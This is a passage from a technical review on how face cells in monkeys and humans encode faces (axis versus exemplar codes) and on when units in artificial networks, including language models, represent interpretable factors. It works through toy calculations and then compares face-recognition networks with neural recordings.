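Vinken, Prince and colleagues argued for a general code in *The neural code for “face cells” is not face-specific* (2023), three years before the switch paper. They recorded how cells in and around macaque face patches responded to hundreds of objects. A cell's responses to non-face objects predicted how selective it was for faces. Colour and simple shape couldn't account for this.

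The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Face selectivity is the difference between a cell's average response to faces and its average response to objects. An axis that points from objects towards faces predicts this difference well, and the object axes that Shi and colleagues found do point that way. But the same axis may not predict which of two faces will drive the cell more. Vinken and colleagues compared the coding of faces and objects but did not look at how it changed over time, so they could not have seen the early agreement give way to a separate code.

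Face cells can also be described by the parts of the face they respond to. In *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches*, Waidmann, Koyano and colleagues (2022) cut photographs of ten monkeys into eyes, mouth, outer face and body, and recombined them into realistic pictures of monkeys that don't exist. They recorded from 208 face-selective cells in AM and a neighbouring patch, AF. In one AM cell, the choice of eyes explained about 38% of the variance in responses to combinations of eyes and mouths, the choice of mouth about 2%, and particular pairings of the two at most 2%. Of the 208 cells, 135 fell into groups that responded mainly to the eyes, the mouth or the outer face. Many of the cells that responded mainly to eyes kept their preferences when the experimenters put the eyes into a different monkey in a different scene, even when the eyes took up only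 0.3% of the picture.

Waidmann and colleagues describe the lack of responses to combinations of features as surprising, because they had expected such responses in cells this far along the pathway. The result supports the axis code. An axis cell adds up the contributions of different features, so changing the eyes should have the same effect whichever mouth is below them. In a cell that stored a particular face, that effect would be more likely to depend on the mouth.

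The result is harder to fit with the idea that each axis spans the whole face. But each of Chang and Tsao's dimensions mixes features from across the face, so even an eye cell would appear to respond to a mixture in their analysis. The 2022 experiment used only ten pairs of eyes, too few to show whether an eye cell's response ramps across all possible eyes, as in an axis code, or peaks at one monkey's eyes, as in an exemplar code.

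Cells might also measure how far a face is from the average one, as Koyano and colleagues proposed for macaque face cells in 2021. In the simplest version, a cell's response depends on distance alone. Face F, at (3, 1), and its opposite, at (−3, −1), are equally far from the average, so they would produce the same response, whereas unit A's responses to them are 8 and 2. A distance cell would also have a trough at the average face in every direction, including directions at right angles to any axis fitted to its responses.

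Chang and Tsao's curves were nearly flat there, which counts against distance as the main influence on a cell's total spike count, though a trough late in the response could still be cancelling an early hump. Shi and colleagues interpret the reversal somewhat similarly, as subtracting what faces have in common so that the differences remain. There is little evidence about faces far from the average. *fMRI evidence that hyper-caricatured faces activate object-selective cortex* describes it as unclear how the brain represents such faces.

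### Recordings from people

Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in the brains of people with severe epilepsy to find where their seizures begin, and the patients can volunteer for experiments while the electrodes are in place. In *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala and hippocampus*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded from 3,581 neurons in 19 patients. The amygdala and hippocampus lie beyond the visual areas and have a large role in memory and emotion. Earlier researchers had found neurons there that respond to one particular person, or to people connected in some way, such as Bill and Hillary Clinton.

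In the first experiment, the patients looked at 500 photographs of 50 celebrities. Of 155 neurons that responded selectively to identity, 53 responded to one celebrity and 102 to several. To test whether the celebrities who shared a neuron looked alike, Cao and colleagues ran the photographs through a face-recognition network and used its activations to arrange them on a two-dimensional map, with similar faces close together. For 42 of the 102 neurons, the celebrities that the neuron responded to all fell within one region of the map. These regions each covered about 2% to 10% of the map and predicted the neurons' responses to new faces.

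Cao and colleagues call this a region-based code. A neuron with this code responds to faces in one neighbourhood but not to more extreme faces in the same direction, so it resembles a broad exemplar code more than an axis code. The regions aren't just a product of t-SNE, the method used to draw the map, which distorts the space to keep neighbours together and can make a straight ramp look curved. Cao and colleagues got the same results in the network's full space. They suggest that the region code is a stage between the axis code of visual cortex and neurons that represent individual people. If so, the axis code describes only one part of the pathway.

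Axis codes also appear in human visual areas. Varun Wadia, Tsao and others recorded from the ventral temporal cortex, which is important for recognising objects, while patients looked at pictures of things such as a bird or a saxophone. Their preprint, *A shared code for perceiving and imagining objects in human ventral temporal cortex*, reports that about 80% of visually responsive neurons had an axis code. The patients then imagined some of the objects. According to Caltech's *Imagine That* (2026), roughly 40% of the neurons became active again and responded much as they had during viewing, so the researchers could reconstruct the imagined objects.

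This extends the axis code from faces to objects and from monkeys to people, a possibility raised in the 2017 abstract. It also shows some stability in the code, since a neuron that reactivated had a similar code without a picture in front of the patient. But Fleming and Dijkstra (2026), in *A neuronal basis for mental imagery*, point out that the feature space came from a deep network. The result shows that a weighted sum of network features describes these neurons well, but not that single units in the network have meaningful axes, because the fit works just as well if the useful information is spread across many units.

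Some of the human axes are easier to name than those of monkey face cells. In *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe*, one channel in the fusiform gyrus tracked the change from natural to artificial objects, and one in the inferior temporal gyrus tracked the change from inanimate to animate objects. Axis codes appeared in about 25% of the channels in the left inferior temporal gyrus, fewer than in the fusiform gyrus. *Neural pathway for visual object coding in the human temporal lobe* also reports axis codes in the ventral temporal cortex. Its recordings are intracranial EEG, which measures the combined activity of many cells around each electrode, so a label that fits the signal may not fit any of the cells that contribute to it.

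### The standard this sets for networks

The first of the five claims has held up best. Linear decoders can read a face from the cells if they account for which part of the response they are reading and, for late responses, whether the face is familiar to the monkey. The second claim, that each cell has one axis, now applies only to one kind of picture in one short time window. Even there, the main evidence is that a fitted axis predicts responses, because the 2017 null-space tests used total spike counts.

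The strict version of the third claim, that the code preserves distances, is now less plausible. The cells are at first more sensitive to the few dimensions in which faces vary most, and later to many finer ones. The responses to two faces that differ in a fine detail therefore move apart, relative to other pairs, even though the pictures stay the same. This means the distances between responses can't be proportional to one fixed set of distances between faces at both times. The eye and mouth cells are the best support so far for the fourth claim, that individual cells' axes match meaningful factors, though "the eyes" is a part of the face and contains many factors. The fifth claim, that the axes stay fixed, is false for most of the face cells that Shi and colleagues tested.

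So it would be unfair to reject a network unit as unlike a face cell because it has different axes for faces and chairs. The fair test is to fit an axis on some faces, check that it predicts the unit's responses to other faces and that those responses stay flat across its null space, and then test whether the axis carries over to objects. If it does, the unit resembles a face cell in the first 50 milliseconds or so of the cell's response, before the switch.

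## Theory: when a single unit should carry a coordinate

A network can keep track of a face's width and complexion without having a unit for either. Suppose the activations of two units are exactly the width x and the complexion y, so face F from the toy population gives 3 and 1. Now turn both units' axes by 45 degrees:

u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (y − x)/√2

The new units respond to face F with about 2.83 and −1.41, neither of which is the face's width or complexion. But a unit in the next layer can still recover the width by computing (u − v)/√2, which is 3. More generally, rotating the next layer's weights by the same 45 degrees leaves its weighted sums unchanged for every face, so the layer can still compute everything it did before.

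The two networks therefore behave identically. A linear decoder does equally well on both, every unit in both has a single axis, and the distances between faces are the same. They differ only on claim 4, that the units' own axes match meaningful factors. As long as the next layer can apply any linear map, training does not favor the readable version. The axes could sit at any angle, and only quarter turns give one unit per factor, so training would produce readable units only by coincidence.

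### What singles out the units' own axes

Most networks are less symmetrical than this because they apply some operations to each unit separately. A layer has a privileged basis when the network's design or training treats the units' axes differently from other directions.

The nonlinear function is the most common cause. A rectified linear unit (ReLU), for example, replaces negative activations with zero. For a face at (3, −1), the readable units output 3 and 0. The rotated units compute 1.41 and −2.83 and output 1.41 and 0, which are the rotated coordinates of a face at (1, 1). The next layer can't undo this difference by rotating its weights, because the two versions discard different information.

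So the angle now matters, but the best angle is not necessarily the readable one. For example, a penalty on the sum of the units' absolute activations encourages codes in which few units are active at once. For a face at (3, 0), the penalty is 3 with readable units and 4.24 with rotated ones, so readable units have the lower penalty if faces usually differ from the average in one factor at a time. But if width and complexion vary independently and uniformly between −1 and 1, the average penalty is slightly lower for rotated units, at about 0.94 compared with 1 for readable ones.

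The optimiser, the rule for adjusting weights during training, can also privilege the units' axes. Plain gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the gradient, which lists the effect of each weight on the error. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, also divides each weight's change by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. On the first step, this leaves only the signs of the gradient. With a gradient of (3, 1), Adam moves the weights along (1, 1). In coordinates turned by 45 degrees, the same gradient is (2.83, −1.41) and Adam moves along (1, −1), which is (1.41, 0) in the original coordinates. Gradient descent makes the same move in either coordinate system. *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* explains that if someone rotates a whole network's parameters, trains it and then undoes the rotation, gradient descent produces the same network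 as ordinary training, while Adam produces a different one.

This seems to matter in real language models. Their layers communicate through the residual stream, a list of numbers for each word to which every layer adds its results. No nonlinear function acts on these numbers one at a time, so the coordinates should be arbitrary. In practice they aren't, as shown by a few "outlier channels", coordinates with unusually large values. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tentatively attributed this to the Adam optimizer, and ruled out rounding errors and the step that rescales the list before each layer. A coordinate can be an outlier without representing anything, so a privileged basis isn't enough for claim 4.

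### Why unlabelled data cannot pick the factors

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that a network cannot learn which axes are meaningful from data with unlabeled factors, unless further assumptions are made. Their theorem is about factors that vary independently of one another. Such factors can always be remixed in infinitely many ways so that every new factor depends on all the old ones, while the new set has exactly the same statistical distribution as the old set.

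In the simplest case, two independent factors, x and y, follow bell curves of equal width. Plotted against each other, they form a round cloud that looks the same after a rotation. Someone who has only the images therefore can't tell whether x and y generated them or the rotated coordinates u and v did. Units that measure x and y are disentangled if x and y generated the images and entangled if u and v did.

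Factors that fill a square evenly can also be remixed without changing their distribution, though not by rotation alone, which turns the square into a diamond. If we stretch each factor separately until it follows a bell curve, rotate the resulting round cloud, and squash each coordinate back, the result fills the square evenly again, and each new factor mixes both of the old ones.

The theorem matters less when some remixes can be ruled out. If the data are linear mixtures of independent factors that don't follow bell curves, independent component analysis can recover the factors. Locatello and colleagues note that real data may have structure that the right assumptions can exploit. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that some models may naturally converge to the disentangled solution. Labels for the factors also help. But a face-recognition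 network learns from names, which don't label width and complexion separately.

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 networks on seven sets of images with known factors, using six methods of the time designed to produce disentangled units, including the β-VAE. How disentangled the units became depended more on the random starting point and the training settings than on the method, and there seemed to be no way to identify the most disentangled networks without labels. Networks with more disentangled units also did not need fewer examples to learn new tasks, though that benefit had been one of the main reasons for wanting such units.

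### The price of a baseline

The theorem leaves out two biological constraints. A neuron can't fire at a negative rate, and firing uses energy. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) argue that together these constraints push neurons towards coding one factor each.

Suppose again that x and y vary independently and take every value from −1 to 1 equally often. The mean of x² is then 1/3. A unit that measures x needs a baseline of 1 to keep its activation from going negative, so its activation is x + 1 and its mean squared activation is 1/3 + 1 = 4/3. Two such units, one per factor, have a total mean squared activation of 8/3.

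A rotated unit measures (x + y)/√2. At the corner (−1, −1) this falls to −√2, so the unit needs a baseline of √2, and its mean squared activation is 1/3 + 2 = 7/3. The second rotated unit has the same mean squared activation, so the total for the two is 14/3.

The variation of the two units adds 2/3 to the total at any angle, so the whole difference comes from the baselines, which add 1 + 1 = 2 for the aligned units and 2 + 2 = 4 for the rotated ones. A mixed unit needs the higher baseline because both of its factors can be at their lowest at the same time.

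Whittington and colleagues prove a general version. They assume that the factors are independent, with equal variances and equal, symmetrical ranges, and that each unit is a non-negative linear function of them. They also fix the units' total variance, since the lowest-energy code would otherwise have no activity. Under these conditions, every code with the lowest energy has at most one factor per unit. Consistent with this result, units in experiments with small linear networks specialised when activations had to be non-negative and training penalised both activity and large weights. Units mixed factors when any one of these constraints was missing. Sparsity penalties did not have the same effect, which is consistent with the calculation above because the factors in these experiments were also uniform.

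A correction to the paper narrows the result considerably. One of the published theorems did not assume that the units are linear in the factors, and without that assumption it is false. The counterexample uses four rectified units, which output the positive part of u, the positive part of −u, and the same for v. None of them ever goes negative, so none needs a baseline. Their mean squared activity is 2/3, against 4/3 for the best linear code with four units and the same total size of output weights. (Both figures are below 8/3 because larger output weights make up for weaker activity.)

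All four units in the counterexample mix width and complexion. Four units that output the positive and negative parts of x and y would also have an energy of exactly 2/3, so minimising energy no longer selects between the two versions. This matters because deep networks contain many rectified units. For nonlinear networks, Whittington and colleagues have experiments, some of them encouraging, but no theorem. When they gave deep ReLU networks the same constraints and a nonlinear mixture of factors, the early layers mixed the factors but units in the later layers specialised.

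### Why the corners matter

The energy argument also depends on which combinations of factors occur. Suppose faces evenly fill the diamond |x| + |y| ≤ 1, so that no face is extreme in both width and complexion. The width still runs from −1 to 1, so an aligned unit needs a baseline of 1, although the mean of x² drops to 1/6. Two aligned units use 2 × (1/6 + 1) = 7/3 units of energy. But x + y never falls below −1, so a rotated unit needs a baseline of only 1/√2, and two rotated units use 2 × (1/6 + 1/2) = 4/3.

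| Faces evenly fill | Cost of aligned units | Cost of units rotated by 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| The square, from −1 to 1 in both factors | 8/3 | 14/3 |
| The diamond, \|x\| + \|y\| at most 1 | 7/3 | 4/3 |

Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, show that the reversal in the diamond is due to the range of the faces, rather than to the dependence between width and complexion that arises because a very wide face can't also be very dark. Width and complexion also become dependent in the square if we remove the faces in the middle, or make wide faces tend to be dark. But as long as we keep a few faces in every corner and the average face at the centre, the baselines don't change, and the energy of the aligned units is still 2 lower than that of the rotated ones.

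For two uncorrelated factors, their rule is that one mixed unit is cheaper than two separate ones if

b² < b₁² + b₂²

where b is the baseline the mixed unit needs and b₁ and b₂ are those of the separate units. For a unit that adds x and y, b is 2 in the square and 1 in the diamond, while b₁ and b₂ are 1 in both. The comparison is therefore 4 against 2 in the square and 1 against 2 in the diamond. Single examples can matter a great deal, because the baseline depends on the most extreme one. Dorrell and colleagues built a dataset in which removing one point was enough to change the best code from separate units to mixed ones.

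The same tendency appeared in nonlinear networks, where the proof doesn't apply. One network received an image with a single lit pixel and had to report which region the pixel was in and where it lay within that region. With non-negative units and energy penalties, each hidden unit specialised in one of the two answers. Leaving out combinations of region and position at the corners of the range made units mix the two answers, but leaving out those along the diagonal did not. Without the constraints, units mixed the answers even when every combination occurred.

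Whittington and colleagues list Chang and Tsao's face cells among the neurons that align with the factors behind the data. The recordings don't support this, since a typical face cell combines about six dimensions of face space. The range argument may explain the mixing better. If faces form a round cloud in face space, with few people extreme in two dimensions at once, then units of equal sensitivity need the same baseline in every direction, so every set of perpendicular axes needs the same total baseline. Cells could then mix dimensions freely, but the argument wouldn't predict which mixture a given cell has.

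### More features than units

So far there has been a unit available for every factor. A network that needs to represent more features than it has units can't give each its own unit, and can't even give each a direction at right angles to all the others. It can still store them as overlapping directions, which is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) introduced a small network to study this. The network squeezes a list of features x into fewer hidden units, h = Wx, and tries to reconstruct the list as

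y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped and b is a list of constants.

With five features and two hidden units, the features' directions can be spaced evenly, 72 degrees apart. The cosine of the angle is about 0.31 between neighbours and about −0.81 between features two places apart. If feature 1 is present with strength 1, the five readouts before the constant and the ReLU are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The two values of 0.31 are interference, a false signal for features that aren't there. A constant of −0.31 removes it, because the ReLU then sets everything except feature 1 to zero. Feature 1 drops to 0.69, but slightly longer weight vectors can bring it back to 1.

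This fails when features 1 and 3 are present together. Their directions add up to one that points at feature 2, and the readouts are 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5 and −0.5. After the constant and the ReLU, only feature 2 is left, at 0.31, so the output omits both features that were present and includes one that wasn't. Superposition is therefore worthwhile only for sparse features, which seldom occur together.

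The example satisfies some of the five claims but not others. Each hidden unit is a linear function of the five features, so it has a single preferred axis and a flat null space, as claim 2 requires. But the first unit responds to all five features, so claim 4 fails. Claim 3 also fails, because neighbouring features are 1.18 apart and other pairs are 1.90 apart, whereas any two would be 1.41 apart if each feature had its own unit. The meaningful directions lie between the units' axes, and sparse autoencoders are meant to find them. Rotating the whole star changes what the units respond to without changing any readout, because no nonlinear function acts on the hidden units.

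According to *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), the feature directions can all be at right angles as long as the network represents no more features than it has hidden units. If it represents more, the directions must overlap, and over a wide range the network still drops some features altogether. The toy networks in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) tended to either represent a feature fully or drop it, giving its direction a length close to 1 or 0. They were more likely to keep the more frequent features. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, changed the amount of superposition.

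It isn't clear how far this carries over to large networks. *Toy Models of Superposition* points out that real layers often contain both units with one clear meaning and units that respond to several unrelated things. One version of its toy network also has both kinds. But the paper treats the exact geometry, such as the star, as much less certain for real networks.

### Distances that predictions do not fix

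A rotation at least leaves distances alone. In language models the freedom is greater. A model ends by taking the dot product of its final activations λ with a list of output weights γ for each word in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities, by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by their sum. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that the following pair of changes has no effect on any prediction:

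γ → Aγ + β and λ → A⁻ᵀλ

Here A is any invertible matrix, A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of its inverse, and β is any fixed list of numbers. The two matrices cancel in the dot product. β adds the same amount to every word's score, so the softmax output doesn't change.

If three texts have final activations (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), the first text is at distance 1 from the second and 2 from the third. Multiplying the first coordinate of all activations by 10 and dividing the first coordinate of every word's output weights by 10 leaves all the scores the same. But the distances become 10 and 2, so the first text is now nearer to the third. Angles also change. The activations (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but they become (10, 1) and (10, −1), which have a cosine of 0.98. Since training depends on the activations only through the model's probabilities, it gives no reason to treat ordinary distance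 as the meaningful one.

Park and colleagues propose measuring angles so that two concepts that can vary independently, such as language (English or French) and gender (male or female), are at right angles. They call such a measure a causal inner product and estimate it from the model's output weights. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) adopts it. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a different measure, which makes a chosen set of basic directions perpendicular.

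For any set of linearly independent directions, some inner product makes them perpendicular, so finding one proves nothing about the concepts. Park and colleagues avoid this circularity by estimating their inner product from the whole vocabulary and then checking it on concepts. But *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the right angles appear practically everywhere, even where they shouldn't. This isn't very surprising, because two random directions in 4,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, which is nearly a right angle. Perpendicular concepts are therefore weak evidence that an inner product is the right one, unless unrelated or random directions are clearly further from perpendicular.

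Recent theory also shows how far a model's predictions determine its final activations. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove that if two models give identical output scores and both use all of their final dimensions, their final activations differ only by an invertible linear map, plus a constant shift if the output has constant terms. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) derives the linear map from equal probabilities, provided the inputs are varied enough. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a related "all-or-none" theorem, by which certain linear properties hold either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none.

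This favors claim 1, because if a linear decoder can read a quantity from one model's final layer, a suitable linear decoder can read it from the final layer of any equivalent model. A linear map also preserves the contrast between axis codes and exemplar codes. A linear ramp stays a linear ramp, and changes that leave its value constant still do so. An exemplar's hump remains a hump, although it may become elongated. But distances, angles and the units' own axes can change.

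*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) extends the point to layers inside the model. A language model selects which earlier words to use by taking dot products between lists of numbers called queries and keys. Here too, a change to the queries can cancel a change to the keys, which leaves the dot products the same. But some methods rely on the angles between keys. KeyDiff, for example, saves memory by deleting stored keys based on how small those angles are. Yao and colleagues note that it can therefore delete the keys for different words in two models that compute the same function. The same change has no effect on the residual stream, so it is not a reason to avoid measuring angles there, and each layer has to be checked separately.

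Yao and colleagues accept that training produces one particular set of weights, whose distances are real. But those distances describe only that training run, and anyone making a broader claim has to show that they are similar in other runs.

### What to expect from each kind of network

| Part of a network | What favours the units' own axes | What theory leads one to expect |
|---|---|---|
| A layer followed by a free linear map | Nothing in the design | Readable units only by coincidence |
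| Non-negative units with penalties on activity and weights | The cost of baselines | One factor per unit if all extreme combinations occur, otherwise mixtures; proved only for linear codes |
| An ordinary ReLU layer | The nonlinear function | Some units may align with factors, but nothing guarantees it |
| A layer with many more features than units | Varies with the design | Units that each respond to several features |
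| The residual stream of a language model | Mainly the optimiser | A few outlier coordinates, with most meanings spread over many |
| The final activations of a language model | Nothing in the predictions | Stable linear decoding, but no fixed distances |

The prediction for face-recognition networks depends on the layer. Hidden layers usually have ReLUs and weight decay, which resemble two of the biological constraints, but a penalty on activity is less common. Many of these networks end in a layer whose outputs the system compares by distance or angle, so training shapes the distances between outputs. But rotating all the outputs together leaves every comparison unchanged, so training on these comparisons gives no reason to expect individual units to be meaningful. Such a layer could be a good metric coordinate system for faces without having interpretable units.

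These arguments compare the efficiency of possible codes, and training may not find the most efficient one. They also start from a given list of factors. Real faces come with no such list, and a unit that seems to mix width and complexion might line up perfectly with a factor that nobody thought to include.

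## Face-cell experiments repeated on face-recognition networks

For faces, a face space gives the experimenter a list of 50 factors before any unit is examined. Chang and Tsao made the first attempt in 2017 with the small network they had trained on 500 people. Raman and Hosoya (2020), in *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties of anterior, but not middle, face-processing*, describe the network's top layer as similar to patch AM. Its units were mostly tuned more to appearance than to shape, and their responses rose steadily along the STA and stayed flat in directions perpendicular to it.

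Dong, Sun and Hu (2019), in *Face representation by deep learning*, ran a much larger test on six face-recognition networks. They concluded that the units encode faces linearly but that the axis model fails. This combination is odd, since an axis code is a linear code for each unit.

### Six networks in one face space

The six networks (DeepID, VGG-Face, ResNet-Face, SphereFace, Light-CNN and ArcFace) are all convolutional and came out between 2014 and 2019. The pictures came from three collections. Multi-PIE provided studio photographs of 249 people, each in seven head directions and ten kinds of lighting. LFW has 13,233 everyday photographs of 5,749 people, and Dong and colleagues selected another 4,000 photographs of 80 people from MegaFace.

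They built a 50-dimensional face space much as Chang and Tsao had, except that software placed the landmarks. They then redrew every face from its 50 numbers, which removed the hair, neck and background. They used these redrawn faces as input to the networks.

Their linear model is

R = TP + b

where P holds the 50 numbers for each face, R holds the units' responses, each row of T holds the 50 weights for one unit, and b holds one constant per unit. They fitted T and b on some of the faces, predicted the responses to the others, and calculated the correlation between predicted and actual responses for each unit. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.

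For VGG-Face on the studio photographs, the average correlation was about 0.6 in layer 14 and almost 0.4 in layer 15, the last before the classification layer. On the everyday photographs, the final layers of the six networks mostly scored above 0.4, and the four newer networks were close to 0.6 or above. Dong and colleagues also used the linear model in reverse, to estimate a face's 50 numbers from the responses and redraw the face. They show sample reconstructions that resemble the originals, but they don't give an error score for the whole set.

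Dong and colleagues next tried the method from the monkey experiment. For each unit, they calculated the STA, projected every face onto it, and fitted a cubic curve to predict the unit's response from the projection. The correlations fell to about 0.25 or lower in most cases, and the reconstructed faces looked very different from the originals. They took this to mean that networks resemble the inferotemporal cortex in broad outline but differ in detail.

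### Why the spike-triggered average did badly

Each row of T gives one unit's response as a weighted sum of the face's coordinates plus a constant, which is the axis-code equation r = c·f + c₀. So the linear model gives every unit its own axis, and its success is evidence for axis tuning. Dong and colleagues also added a cubic curve to the linear model's output. This combination is the axis model with a different estimate of the axis, and it performed as well as the linear model alone.

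The two methods therefore differ only in how they find the axis. Unlike regression, the STA is biased when some coordinates vary more than others. Suppose a face space has two uncorrelated coordinates, x and y, with means of zero and variances of 100 and 1. A unit responds with a baseline plus 0.1x + y, so its true axis is (0.1, 1). The two coordinates contribute equally to the variance of the unit's response, because 0.1² × 100 and 1² × 1 both equal 1.

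The STA multiplies each weight by the variance of its coordinate, so it points along (0.1 × 100, 1 × 1) = (10, 1), about 79 degrees away from the true axis. The correlation between 10x + y and the unit's response is

(100 + 1) / √(2 × (100² + 1²)) ≈ 0.71

although the unit is perfectly linear and has no noise. Regression would recover (0.1, 1) and give a correlation of 1. The STA would do so too if the experimenter first divided each coordinate by its standard deviation.

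With 50 coordinates the loss can be larger. If they all contribute equally to a unit's response and their variances fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3, ..., 1/50, the same calculation gives a correlation of 0.50. The error of the best linear prediction is uncorrelated with any weighted sum of the coordinates, so a unit that scores 0.6 with regression would score 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.30 with the STA, close to the 0.25 that Dong and colleagues found.

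The bias could also explain the failed reconstructions. A second unit with weights of (0.1, −1) has an axis almost opposite to the first unit's (cosine −0.98), but their STAs, (10, −1) and (10, 1), point in almost the same direction (cosine 0.98). A decoder that uses the STAs as axes therefore gets little information about any coordinate except the one that varies most.

Dong and colleagues don't consider this explanation. They don't mention rescaling their coordinates, and principal component analysis produces coordinates with unequal variances unless they are rescaled. They don't report the variances, so the size of the bias in their data is uncertain. Their own explanation is that the linear model has many more fitted parameters. But the STA also has 50 numbers estimated from the data, and they tested on new faces, where a model with too many parameters usually does worse.

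### What a single axis leaves out

Even the better result leaves most of the variance unexplained, since a correlation of 0.6 corresponds to 36% of the variance and one of 0.4 to 16%. In the monkeys, one axis explained 57%, and noise limited the maximum to about 72%. A network has no such noise, because the same picture always produces the same activations. Dong and colleagues had also generated the pictures from the 50 numbers, so the pictures contained no other information.

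So the missing 64% of the variance must come from responses that aren't linear in face space. If the responses only curved along the fitted axis, the cubic curve should have captured much of this variance, but it made no difference. Most of it therefore probably comes from changes at right angles to the axis, where claim 2 requires a flat response. The units have a preferred direction in face space, but their responses seem to vary more at right angles to it than those of AM cells did in the grids of engineered faces.

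The comparison puts the networks at a slight disadvantage. Chang and Tsao's main experiment used faces looking straight ahead, while these photographs included heads turned up to 45 degrees and, in the everyday collections, many expressions. Turning the head changes the landmarks and the shading together in ways that a linear model fits poorly. A fair test would keep the head still, estimate each unit's axis by regression and then generate new faces that vary at right angles to that axis, as Chang and Tsao did.

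### Recognition from predicted responses

If the linear model captures how a network processes faces, the responses it predicts should be about as useful for recognising people as the network's real responses. Dong and colleagues tested this in two ways.

The first was to name the person in a Multi-PIE photograph. A version of VGG-Face with only its final layer retrained on these people was right 99.5% of the time when the test pictures differed from the training pictures only in lighting, and 59% to 76% of the time when the head directions were new. Linear classifiers trained on the predicted responses of layers 14 and 15 did about as well or better.

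This is less impressive than it sounds. The predicted responses are Tp + b, where p is the list of 50 numbers for a face. A linear classifier multiplies them by some weights W and adds constants c, which gives

W(Tp + b) + c = (WT)p + (Wb + c)

This is a linear classifier applied to the 50 numbers. Unless T discards some of the 50 dimensions, the classifier can separate people in every way that a linear classifier on the original numbers could. The scores therefore mostly show that the face space contains enough information to tell 249 people apart. Dong and colleagues don't report the obvious comparison, a classifier trained directly on the 50 numbers.

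The other test was verification, deciding whether two photographs show the same person by comparing the distance between their two sets of responses with a threshold. The distance between two faces p and q is now the length of T(p − q), so it depends on how strongly the network's units respond to each kind of difference. The predicted responses came close to the real ones on both LFW and MegaFace, while the responses predicted from the STA did worse.

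This is some evidence for a loose version of claim 3, since distances in a stretched copy of face space could nearly replace the network's own distances for this task. The copy is stretched more in some directions than in others, so it doesn't preserve the original distances. Dong and colleagues don't report verification with distances in the unstretched space, so it's unclear whether the stretching helps.

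### Ramps from the first layer on

Raman and Hosoya avoided the problem with the STA by sampling their 2,000 test faces with the same spread in all 50 dimensions. They trained a seven-layer AlexNet-type network on photographs of 2,622 people and kept only the units that responded at least twice as strongly to faces as to objects. They then repeated on these units four experiments that others had run on monkeys, using the same kinds of pictures and the same analyses.

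| Finding in monkeys | Closest match in the network |
|---|---|
| AM cells distinguish people across many head directions | The top layer |
| AM cells respond more to appearance than to shape | Layers 5 to 7 |
| Cells in the middle patch ML respond to particular head directions | Layers 3 to 5 |
| ML cells respond more to shape than to appearance | Layer 1, but weakly |
| Each ML cell varies with only a few of 19 features of a cartoon face | The lower layers |
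| ML cells prefer certain contrasts of light and dark around the eyes and nose | No layer |

The top layer matched AM in each comparison, but no single layer matched ML. In the contrast experiment, for example, most units were sensitive to the brightness of the forehead, the largest part of the drawing. Raman and Hosoya found the same pattern in VGG-Face and in six variants of their own network with different numbers of layers or filters. They add that the monkey experiments may have sampled different groups of ML cells, in which case one would not expect a single layer to match them all.

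The ramps and flat null spaces that Chang and Tsao had found in monkeys also appeared in the networks, in lower layers as well as higher ones. In the experiment with cartoon faces, most units in every layer responded most strongly at one extreme of a feature and most weakly at the other.

For the first layer, this follows almost directly from how the faces are made. If a face has the average shape, the brightness of any one of its pixels is

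m + a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + … + a₂₅p₂₅

where m is the pixel's brightness in the average face, the a's are the face's 25 appearance coordinates, and each p gives the effect of one coordinate on this pixel. A unit in the first layer adds up weighted pixels, so its sum is also a constant plus a weighted sum of the a's. It has a single axis among the appearance dimensions, and its response is perfectly flat at right angles to that axis. This would be true even if its weights were random. Changes in shape move the pixels around, so for them it is only roughly true.

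Raman and Hosoya give a similar reason, that signals in the lower layers have gone through fewer nonlinear steps and that simple local filters can easily respond to the parameters that control a face. Linear decoders recovered facial features better from the lower layers than from the higher ones. Ramps in a late layer are more interesting because the steps in between could have destroyed them. But they may be left over from the pixels, and training for recognition may have contributed little to them. Dong and colleagues did not compare their network with an untrained one. Raman and Hosoya did, and the untrained network's results were generally far from those of the face patches, though a few were surprisingly close.

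Training had a clearer effect on whether an axis stays the same when the head turns. Raman and Hosoya estimated each unit's STA from frontal faces and again from profiles, then correlated the two sets of weights for each dimension of face space. The average correlation rose from 0.08 in the first layer to 0.22 in the top layer, compared with 0.31 in AM. It was weaker in networks trained on general photographs or flowers, although both resembled AM in some other ways. Training on face recognition therefore seems to make the axes more stable, which supports part of claim 5, but with a correlation of 0.22, a unit's weights can still differ greatly between the two views.

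### Identity, gender and viewpoint in 512 units

None of these experiments can show whether a unit's axis corresponds to a factor a person could name. *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification* (Parde, Hill and colleagues, 2020) examined three such factors: the person's identity, their sex, and the direction their head is turned. The network had 101 layers, was trained on 5.7 million images of 58,020 people, and described each face with 512 output units. The test set contained about 22,000 photographs of 3,531 other people.

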